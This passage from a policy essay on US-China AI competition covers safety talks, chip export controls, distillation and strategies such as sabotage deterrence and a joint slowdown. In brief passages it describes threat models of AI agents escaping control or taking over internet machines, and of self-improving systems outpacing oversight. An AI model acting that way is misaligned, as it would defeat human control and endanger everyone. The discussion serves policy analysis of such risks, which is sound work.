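Cooperating on external safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, benefits Americans less when a Chinese developer publishes its model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. The Foreign Affairs essay recommends this cooperation because developers can discuss external safeguards without revealing how their models work. For models with published weights, better tests are more valuable than better filters, provided that the developer tests the model before publishing it and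 is willing to hold it back if it fails.

### Whether the talks are only for show

Another criticism is that talks let leaders appear responsible without changing anything. In a separate commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Jeffrey Prescott accuses Washington, Beijing and the AI industry of choosing "ceremony over action" at a Trump-Xi summit. The German Marshall Fund says earlier official contacts produced little but frustration, though it thinks new talks could help prepare for more serious coordination.

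Governments can also use talks to win concessions. Sheehan argues that the United States should walk away if China offers safety measures only in return for looser chip controls, because a government that doesn't care about a danger will put little effort into the work. This may be too strict, since a good safety test still works when a company installs it for a bad reason. But a government that regards testing as a favour to its rival could stop testing whenever the two countries quarrel over chips.

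Officials could answer the criticism that cooperation is only for show with a small, public project. Each government could name its testers, have them examine the same downloadable model within three months, and publish the parts of the results that would not help an attacker. If they can't manage that with a model anyone can obtain, they are unlikely to cooperate on testing unreleased ones.

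## Chips, export controls and the competition that continues

While their officials discuss safety, the United States and China keep denying each other technology. Rudd's framework allows this, since he named semiconductors as a field for open competition. But agreeing to compete doesn't settle how much pressure each side may apply, or whether pressure over chips will damage cooperation elsewhere. When Washington tightened its chip rules in October 2023, Rhodium Group's *All In* described the policy as a bet that the United States could pressure an economically insecure China and manage the consequences "with diplomatic guardrails".

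### How the American controls work

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration barred American companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. It also restricted exports of the machines that make such chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the policy a landmark in relations between the two countries. Washington claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan using American equipment, has to follow the rules.

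The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the export controls, scores each chip on "total processing performance". The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Since October 2023, a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more has generally needed a licence to go to China.

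BIS changed its test because the first one was easy to get around. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the 2022 rule relied too heavily on the speed at which chips exchange data, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. BIS also underestimated what a developer could do with many weaker chips. Nvidia responded to the 2023 limit with the H20, which scores only about 2,400. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well. Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that supporters of the controls saw the chip as the last gap in the hardware rules because it is useful for running finished models. In July the administration let sales resume.

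### What China may buy, and why it gets so little

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. The next month, BIS began reviewing applications case by case. Washington still forbids sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which scores about 36,000. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

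Few H200s have reached Chinese data centres. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under import licences that Beijing grants case by case. Most of each company's allowance must stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

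By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Those 600,000 would be about 3 percent of the advanced AI chips Epoch AI has counted worldwide. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

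These figures are hard to reconcile. Even at $20,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost $12 billion, five times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Some of the chips in Hong Kong may have come through other sellers, or Reuters' two unnamed sources may have overestimated the stock.

The main obstacle to H200 sales in China is probably getting Beijing's permission. Bessent instead blames a "paucity of orders" as China builds its own chips, but Chinese companies clearly want American ones. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion.

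Chinese officials worry about depending on American technology. In July they reportedly planned to allow imports of fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training models, and wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese processors. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had given them reason to worry in July 2025, when he said the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

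### The rule on remote access

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such cloud access a "path of least resistance" around the chip controls. On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule to close that path, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

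Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains what changed:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies to other countries under American arms embargoes.
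- "Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, either in one data centre or across several linked ones.
- Data centres that already provide this much must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue.
- Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned users are exempt under certain conditions.

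A combined score of 12 million equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. With 760 H200s, a developer would take about ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the limit is far too low to single out the largest training runs. The rule also covers a Chinese shop or bank that rents a moderately large cluster to answer customers' questions. It therefore limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in general, not just China's training of frontier models abroad.

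The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". In the preceding months, Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Chinese officials thus saw the Commerce Department speeding up chip sales to China while the Treasury cut off remote access to chips. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, also leads the American side in the AI dialogue.

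### What China can withhold

China's strongest leverage is in rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and hard drives. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Within weeks Ford had to stop work at a factory in Chicago for lack of magnets.

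In late September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by those on the Entity List. Ten days later Beijing announced it would require licences for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, copying the American practice of controlling foreign goods that depend on American technology. It would also review case by case any exports intended for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. Both governments suspended their new rules that November as part of the trade truce.

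The episode suggests that each country can hurt the other enough to make it back down, at least for a while. But using that power tends to weaken it. American and European governments are now paying for new mines and magnet factories, much as Beijing is paying for chip plants.

On 16 October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft would cover setting up restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website or app. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Americans would benefit if Beijing used the list to keep the weights of a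 dangerous model from spreading, but it could equally use the list to keep foreigners from learning how its models work.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese companies collecting answers from American models in violation of their terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

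If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the total would be 32 billion tokens. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion, about 500 times as many. Distillation on this scale cannot replace a model's basic training, so Chinese developers still need chips. But developers can use well-chosen answers to teach a trained model to reason or use tools, which would otherwise take many costly experiments. Distillation can therefore give them part of what a rival's computing power has produced without their obtaining the chips.

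It also creates a problem for shared safety work. A Chinese team testing an American model through its public interface would send it thousands of questions and keep the answers, which is also how a company would distil the model. Unless the two governments registered such testers, American developers would probably block them.

### Whether the controls slow Chinese AI

Server prices are better evidence that export controls work than China's 15 percent share of the computing power in the 2025 supercomputer dataset, because that share could also reflect American companies' far higher spending. Sellers could not have tripled the price of an H200 server in a year if lack of money were the main limit on Chinese companies. A server with Blackwell chips, which Washington forbids outright, costs more than 20 million yuan. Beijing's import limits explain part of the H200 price, but not the shortage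 of Blackwell chips.

Developers' statements also suggest that the controls matter. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The best recent evidence on timing comes from unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). They said that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would advance half as fast and fall about six months further behind in the first year. Companies with more chips in China would fall behind by less.

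Domestic chips have not yet filled the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a third of the number of H200s now reported in Hong Kong. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He argues in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. Both accounts may be right, since Huawei can dominate sales in China and still make too few chips to meet demand.

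Smuggling makes all these estimates less certain. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The widest current inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after Washington banned sales to Chinese-owned companies everywhere. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then obtained a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing, and used the financing to buy AI chips.

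Huang has now acknowledged that some Nvidia chips ended up in China. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports his defence that Nvidia did not know. Senators from both parties questioned him about Megaspeed on 3 December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), but according to McGuire, nobody learned how many chips had ended up in China. Until that number is known, Chinese progress "despite the controls" can't show that the controls fail, because part of it may have depended on chips they were meant to keep out.

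Almost everyone who supplies evidence on the controls has a stake in the answer.

| Source | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Sales preserve American influence | Nvidia's revenue from China |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | The United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking machines | Weaker competitors |
| Bessent | China is "probably many years behind" in chips | Defending a policy he helps run |
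| Moonshot | Losing rented chips would double its release times | A case for looser rules or more Chinese chips |
| McGuire | Controls protect a vital lead | Worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council |
| Triolo | Controls have failed and increase the danger | Advises companies on China at a consultancy |

The controls have very probably slowed Chinese developers, but no one can say by how many months. They clearly have not stopped Chinese development. Four years after the first rules, a Chinese model matched the hacking skills of a leading American model that was about five months older.

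### Bargaining power, time or a trap

Triolo argues that this slowdown does not justify the harm the controls do. He says they have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars and provoked retaliation over minerals. He writes that they treat China as an enemy to be held back, and so have blocked, and will continue to block, any common rules for AI safety. He also fears that they increase the risk of war, because Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to AGI with chips made there.

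The diplomatic record doesn't support the strongest part of this argument. Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI a month after the October 2023 controls, and issued their statement on nuclear weapons a year later. Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting on the day the remote access rule took effect. Controls did help spoil the Geneva talks, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the things that could test the current détente. But so far they have made cooperation harder without preventing it. His warning about Taiwan is more difficult to judge, because the danger would appear only if one side seemed close to a decisive advantage.

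The best argument for the controls is that they give American defenders more time to prepare. The day before the Senate hearing, the National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because of advances in AI. If defenders learn what a new model can do five months before anyone can download a similar Chinese one, they have five months to repair their systems, and doubling the lag would give them ten. This benefit doesn't depend on China's cooperation, or on American laboratories using their lead to slow down.

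The case for export controls is weaker if they make Beijing more determined to win. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a wider lead adds no safety if the rival's enmity grows in the same proportion. Nobody has measured how the controls have affected the lead or the enmity.

The controls have gained Washington little in bargaining over AI safety. In July 2025 Lutnick said that renewed H20 sales were part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. The two presidents discussed AI safety at the May 2026 summit, but the American trade representative said that chip controls never came up, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The H200 is also a weak bargaining chip because Beijing is blocking most imports of it. Rented access to Blackwell chips is worth more to Chinese laboratories, and the new rule gives Washington something it could later trade.

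Beijing refuses chips that its companies badly want but keeps sending officials to the AI talks, which suggests that it sees dependence on American technology as a trap but does not see cooperation that way. That could change if Washington used the talks to find targets for new controls. For example, a shared safety test might reveal which Chinese laboratory was strongest, and Washington might sanction that laboratory a month later.

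### What would make the competition predictable

Rudd wanted each side to know what the other would do, even where they competed without restraint. Recent technology controls have rarely been that predictable.

| Measure | Warning before it took effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| American worldwide licensing system for chips, January 2025 | Four months | Washington dropped it days before companies had to comply |
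| American licence requirement for the H20, April 2025 | None in public | Washington let sales resume in July |
| American rule on subsidiaries of listed companies, September 2025 | None | Suspended after six weeks |
| Chinese rare earth rules for foreign goods, October 2025 | Under two months | Suspended before they took full effect |
| Chinese list of 23 AI technologies, October 2026 | Published as a draft, but exporters must already register | Final list still to come |
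| American remote access rule, November 2026 | Three days, plus 90 for existing services | Public comments until 19 January 2027 |

The two governments withdrew or suspended all four of the 2025 measures within about four months. A Chinese official who watched this may reasonably conclude that any new American rule is a starting point for negotiation, and that China should retaliate in response.

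Longer notice would help, but it would also give buyers time to stock up. As new Dutch licensing rules were coming into force in 2023, Chinese buyers' share of machine sales at the Dutch company ASML rose from 24 to 46 percent in a single quarter, although part of the rise came from older orders. A government that wants to stop purchases therefore can't announce a ban months ahead. It could still tell its counterpart privately a day or two before publication, explain the reason and give a date for reviewing the rule. Bessent and He speak often enough to do this.

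Laws are more stable than regulations, and their slow passage gives everyone warning. Congress is considering three measures as part of its annual defence bill, and McGuire expects them to pass by the end of 2026. One would forbid sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, another would ban exports of the most advanced ASML machines that China can still buy, and the third would require exported chips to report their location. Beijing was already denouncing these plans in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). But a president can't trade away what Congress has fixed in law, so for each control Washington has to choose between giving China a stable rule to plan around and keeping the rule open to negotiation.

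Stating a clear purpose for the controls would be easier than either. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. If that is the purpose, nothing China does could get the controls eased, so they can't serve as bargaining power. Lutnick, by contrast, wants to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology, which would mean selling them more. BIS says the remote access rule is meant to stop companies from evading existing limits, but that doesn't explain what those limits are for.

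If Washington tied the purpose of its export controls to a particular danger, Beijing would know what it could change. For instance, Washington could say that it will license more rented computing power to Chinese developers that test their models for hacking skills before publishing the weights and don't release models that fail. Beijing could similarly say which military uses of rare earths it wants to prevent, and not restrict supplies to car factories.

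## Rival strategies: winning outright, deterrence and a joint slowdown

Export controls can slow China down, but they don't define how the United States wants the rivalry to end. Managed competition doesn't either, which is one of the main complaints against it. Critics have proposed three other strategies. The United States could try to win, each country could threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects, or both could slow AI development together.

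### Winning the rivalry instead of managing it

*No Substitute for Victory* (Pottinger and Gallagher, 2024) is the best-known case for winning. Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher led the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They complain that managing competition puts "processes over outcomes". Biden sent five cabinet-level officials to China between May and August 2023. In return he got the AI dialogue, tentative help against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and renewed talks between the two militaries, which Beijing had broken off. Pottinger and Gallagher saw little value in the AI dialogue because, they wrote, Beijing was already spreading AI-made fake images to Americans.

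They compare this policy to détente, the American attempt in the 1970s to ease tensions with the Soviet Union. Washington cut defence spending and said less about human rights, while Moscow kept arming, backed communist forces in Africa and invaded Afghanistan.

For Pottinger and Gallagher, victory means that China's rulers give up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, in war or short of it, and that the Chinese people look for ways to govern themselves without repression. They would have Washington raise defence spending from about 3 percent of national income to 4 or 5 percent and spend an extra $20 billion a year for five years on deterring an attack on Taiwan. Washington would also end China's normal trading status and extend export bans like those on chips to quantum computing and biotechnology. They accept that relations would get worse first.

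Pottinger and Gallagher disagree with Rudd most sharply about what makes Beijing dangerous. In *What Does America Want from China?*, a reply to their critics, they argue that communist dictatorships become more aggressive as they become more comfortable. They cite Richard Pipes, a historian who advised Reagan and thought only failure at home would restrain the Soviet Union. If they are right, the calm decade Rudd wants would give Chinese leaders time to repair their economy and then more confidence to use force.

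Rush Doshi, who had worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, called seeking total victory a bad bet. In a reply quoted in ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*, he wrote that Chinese leaders who thought Washington wanted such a victory would have "little reason to exercise restraint", and that the end of communism in Russia eventually led to Vladimir Putin. He prefers "tactical reassurance", which means telling Beijing what Washington is and isn't doing on particular subjects such as technology and Taiwan. Jessica Chen Weiss and James Steinberg, two former State Department officials, added that American allies would not join a contest of "us versus them".

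Pottinger and Gallagher deny calling for regime change. But Doshi quotes their hope for a China "free from communist dictatorship", and party leaders would probably see little difference between that and regime change. In the race model, leaders who expect an American victory to end their rule have the highest possible enmity, and therefore the least reason to take precautions with AI.

The Cold War is ambiguous evidence for a strategy of winning outright. Soviet power did decline after Reagan increased the pressure, but the Soviet economy was already failing, and Reagan found a partner in Gorbachev. Xi has said he regards Gorbachev's surrender as a disgrace. ChinaTalk points out that Reagan's approach nearly led to nuclear war in 1983, when Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer might be cover for an attack. Pottinger and Gallagher answer that China's economy is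 similar in size to the Soviet Union's, relative to America's. The CIA put the Soviet economy at 57 percent of America's in the 1970s, and China's was about 65 percent when they wrote. But China also has leverage over American industry that the Soviet Union never had, since it can stop a Ford factory by withholding magnets.

Doshi's reply still doesn't say how the competition ends. Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan came closest to an answer in 2019, before they joined the Biden administration. The Hill quotes their aim of "a steady state of clear-eyed coexistence" on terms that favour American interests and values. But this gives the United States no way to tell whether it is getting closer to that state. The aim also suits AI poorly, because a relationship can't stay steady for long if either country might gain a large advantage within months.

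Trump's second administration has moved further from Pottinger's position than Biden's did. It accepted Beijing's phrase "strategic stability" and licensed exports of the H200 chip to China. So nobody has tested the strategy of winning outright against China, and the main evidence for it still comes from the Cold War.

### A lead that buys time, or a race that brings clarity

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win for a different reason. In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024, he argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that a close race would leave no time to make it safe. A two-year lead would let the United States use some of that time to work on safety and still finish first, but a two-month lead would not. Once China had clearly lost, he proposed, Washington would offer it a deal: the United States would leave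 the Chinese government alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

This plan has a more definite ending than *No Substitute for Victory*, and it would leave the Communist Party in power. It also accounts for the danger of losing control of AI. But the United States doesn't have the lead the plan requires. On the hacking test that alarmed the House committees, the best Chinese model was about five months behind. If American laboratories spent three months of that lead on safety, they would be only about two months ahead.

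Supporters of managed competition object mainly to the timing of Aschenbrenner's offer. The United States would make it only once it no longer needed anything from China, so Chinese leaders would have little reason to believe a promise to leave them alone. They would also have to watch the gap grow until they could not close it, and Rendall and colleagues think they might attack before then. The promise would be more believable if the United States made it now, while China could still retaliate if the United States broke it.

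That reply leaves open where the time for safety work would come from. Talks and warning channels can help two governments survive an accident, but they don't give a laboratory more time for testing when a rival is close behind.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University offered another argument for speed in "Racing toward clarity", an essay in a 2025 RAND collection. She wrote that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable by shortening the period in which nobody knows what AGI can do. On her view this period is the most dangerous because each government can imagine the worst about the other, so shortening it would leave fewer chances to miscalculate. Rendall and colleagues also cite Kreps for the idea that AGI might reduce misperception directly, since it could be less prone to bias and emotion than leaders are.

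The American build-up against an imaginary Soviet missile lead supports part of this. But better information calms rivals only when it is reassuring. If two governments learned that AGI would bring lasting dominance and that they were almost level, they would have more reason to hurry, as Emery-Xu and colleagues found in their model. Faster development could also bring loss of control sooner, when researchers know less about preventing it.

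Kreps's argument does expose a weakness in managed competition, which is easier to sustain while leaders doubt that AI will be decisive. That doubt is shrinking as the models improve, and a framework that both governments accept because they are unsure about AGI might not outlast their uncertainty.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume, contrary to Aschenbrenner, that each superpower would try to stop the other from winning. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI at the time. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

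The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that rivals have a reason to stop a state's superintelligence project before it succeeds, whether or not the state could control the result. If the state keeps control, it can threaten its rivals, and if it loses control, the system threatens everyone. Chinese and American officials who disagreed completely about the technical risk could therefore still reach the same conclusion.

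The available methods range from spying and covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat might be enough to deter, and that the superpowers are already in this position whether they like it or not. They would also have states keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and compete to use AI in the economy and the armed forces. Their proposal looks much like Rudd's, with the threat of sabotage added.

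Deterrence has to meet three conditions. The rival must detect the project in time, the threat to act must be believable, and the sabotage must stop the project without starting a war. Suppose each of the first two has an 80 percent chance, and the sabotage, if attempted, also has an 80 percent chance of working. The chance of stopping the project is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51 percent. Let G be what a state gains if its bid for dominance succeeds, and L what it loses if a rival wrecks the project. The bid is not worth making if the chance that the rival stops it is greater than

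G / (G + L)

If the loss is as large as the gain, this threshold is 50 percent, and the threat is just strong enough. But the loss from a wrecked project might be only some money and a year's work. If the loss is a tenth of the gain, the threshold is 91 percent, and each of the three chances would have to be about 97 percent.

Nuclear deterrence is much easier by this measure. A government that started a nuclear war could lose its cities. If that loss is 100 times what it hoped to gain, even a 1 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. Adding further punishment, such as attacks on other targets, could make sabotage more frightening, but it would also make war more likely.

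Detection is probably the hardest condition to meet, since satellites can't show whether the models in a data centre have begun to improve themselves. There may also be no clear moment to watch for. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has been speeding up progress across the industry since about the summer of 2026. If laboratories hand over research to AI a little at a time, a rival has to decide which step is worth fighting over.

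A rival that waits for better evidence may be too late, because once a model is finished, its developer can copy it onto a few hard drives, and destroying the data centre where it was trained would no longer remove it. The rival therefore has to act early, when the project looks most like ordinary research. The threat is less believable as a result, since that is when one nuclear power is least likely to attack another.

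Sabotage would also make accidents harder to interpret. Suppose a training run at a Chinese laboratory fails, and its engineers can't tell whether the cause was a software fault or an American attack. If both governments practise sabotage, officials would have good reason to suspect an attack. They would also trust messages on the incident channel less, since a saboteur would also claim that its agent had escaped by accident.

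In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of the proposal by arguing that capable countries would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed to endanger their survival, with or without a theory of deterrence. The useful question is then whether stabilising measures can make these threats predictable. This is a good answer to people who find the idea reckless, but a weaker one to people who doubt that the threat would work, since a threat that fails to stop a project can still provoke a war.

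Supporters of managed competition can reply that only their approach provides what deterrence needs. Each side has to know in advance which projects the other would attack, and officials need a way to explain an ambiguous event quickly. Rudd treated a cyberattack as the kind of apparent breach that senior officials should discuss before anyone responded, but under MAIM a state might launch one as a matter of policy.

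But if talks between officials make clear that one country is about to build superintelligence and will not stop, Rudd's framework has no penalty, because it relies on both sides preferring to wait. MAIM at least gives the other country a way to respond, by sabotaging the project.

### What a joint slowdown asks of the laboratories

The remaining strategy is for both countries to agree to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. It asks the US government to support "an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that work. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it doesn't name China.

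*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the first signatures on 29 July, and the total later reached 1,386. The signers are a small share of the industry. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi) reproduces a count of 546 signers among about 5,570 people at Anthropic, 350 among 10,470 at OpenAI and 199 among 10,220 at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, or 4 percent overall. But the signers include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement.

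The signers disagree about what should happen next. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks the United States and China would be enough to start with. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wants the option of a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, warned that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle to a slowdown in its headline. A company that slows down alone loses customers to one that doesn't. Sam Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, so a company can stop for a while after a scare. The dilemma applies when there has been no scare, or when the rival has not had one.

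### Amodei's plan, and why it includes export controls

Amodei published the first of two essays on the subject in September 2026. He was worried about both self-improving AI and the Hugging Face attack. He thought that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

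His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in order. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He expects some steps to be much harder than others.

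In November, Amodei (2026) turned much of this into an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit could mean waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and says democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. He wants Washington to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

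An example shows why he wants both. Suppose an American laboratory needs four months to develop each new generation of models and the law makes it wait another three, so its next two generations arrive in months 7 and 14. A Chinese laboratory that starts five months behind, works at the same speed and doesn't wait would match them in months 9 and 13, taking the lead with the second. If a shortage of chips doubled its development time to eight months, it would match them in months 13 and 21 and stay behind. Export controls could therefore let the United States slow down for a while without China's consent.

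To Beijing, the same example looks like an arrangement in which America rests while China is held back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wants both cooperation from China and restrictions on it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Stan remarks that the ministry treated one executive's essay as if it were White House policy. But two months later, Washington restricted remote access to chips, one of the measures Amodei had requested.

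Amodei's case also has critics in the United States. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not automatically produce military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, allies and engineers. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. The essays discuss that much less than they discuss American laboratories.

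### Treaties, and the problem of freezing the lead

Proposals for a treaty would require far more of China. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The signers included Andrew Yao, so the idea has at least some prominent support in China. The draft agreement that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations is more specific.

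That limit would have stopped models that Chinese companies have already released. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations for each token and each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) that the model uses on it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so it needed roughly

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

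which is three times the limit. Beijing would have to stop its leading companies from repeating what they did in 2025, and Washington would have to do the same to much larger American projects.

The form of a slowdown affects who would accept it. A common speed limit would roughly preserve the American lead, so Americans who think democracies must stay ahead should prefer it. Beijing should prefer a ceiling, which would let China catch up until both countries reached the same level. The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly comparable forces when they first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, so neither had to accept being second, whereas China would be signing an AI agreement while behind.

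No official account of the 2026 summits so far mentions an offer by Beijing to slow AI development. Xi's principle of keeping AI under human control is compatible with a slowdown but does not commit China to one.

Supporters of managed competition can reply that the two governments should start with promises they can keep and check. The governments have no shared register of chips and no inspections, and they have held only one confirmed session of their renewed dialogue. A ban that neither trusted the other to observe might collapse at the first accusation, and the incident channel might collapse as a result. Rudd also put technology among the fields of open competition, and many officials on both sides would not agree to stop competing in it.

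The problem with this reply is that the talks are slow. The governments held their first AI talks six months after the Woodside summit and their next four months after the Beijing summit. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is roughly right, they might hold two or three more sessions before the danger he describes arrives. Managed competition can make a fast race less likely to end in war, but it has no means of slowing the race.

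### The four strategies compared

| Strategy | What is at stake | Need for trust | Need for verification | If the other side cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed competition | A war or shared accident that both would lose | Low, but each must believe the other prefers to wait | Moderate, and higher for promises about AI | The two sides can complain or withdraw cooperation, but have no agreed penalty |
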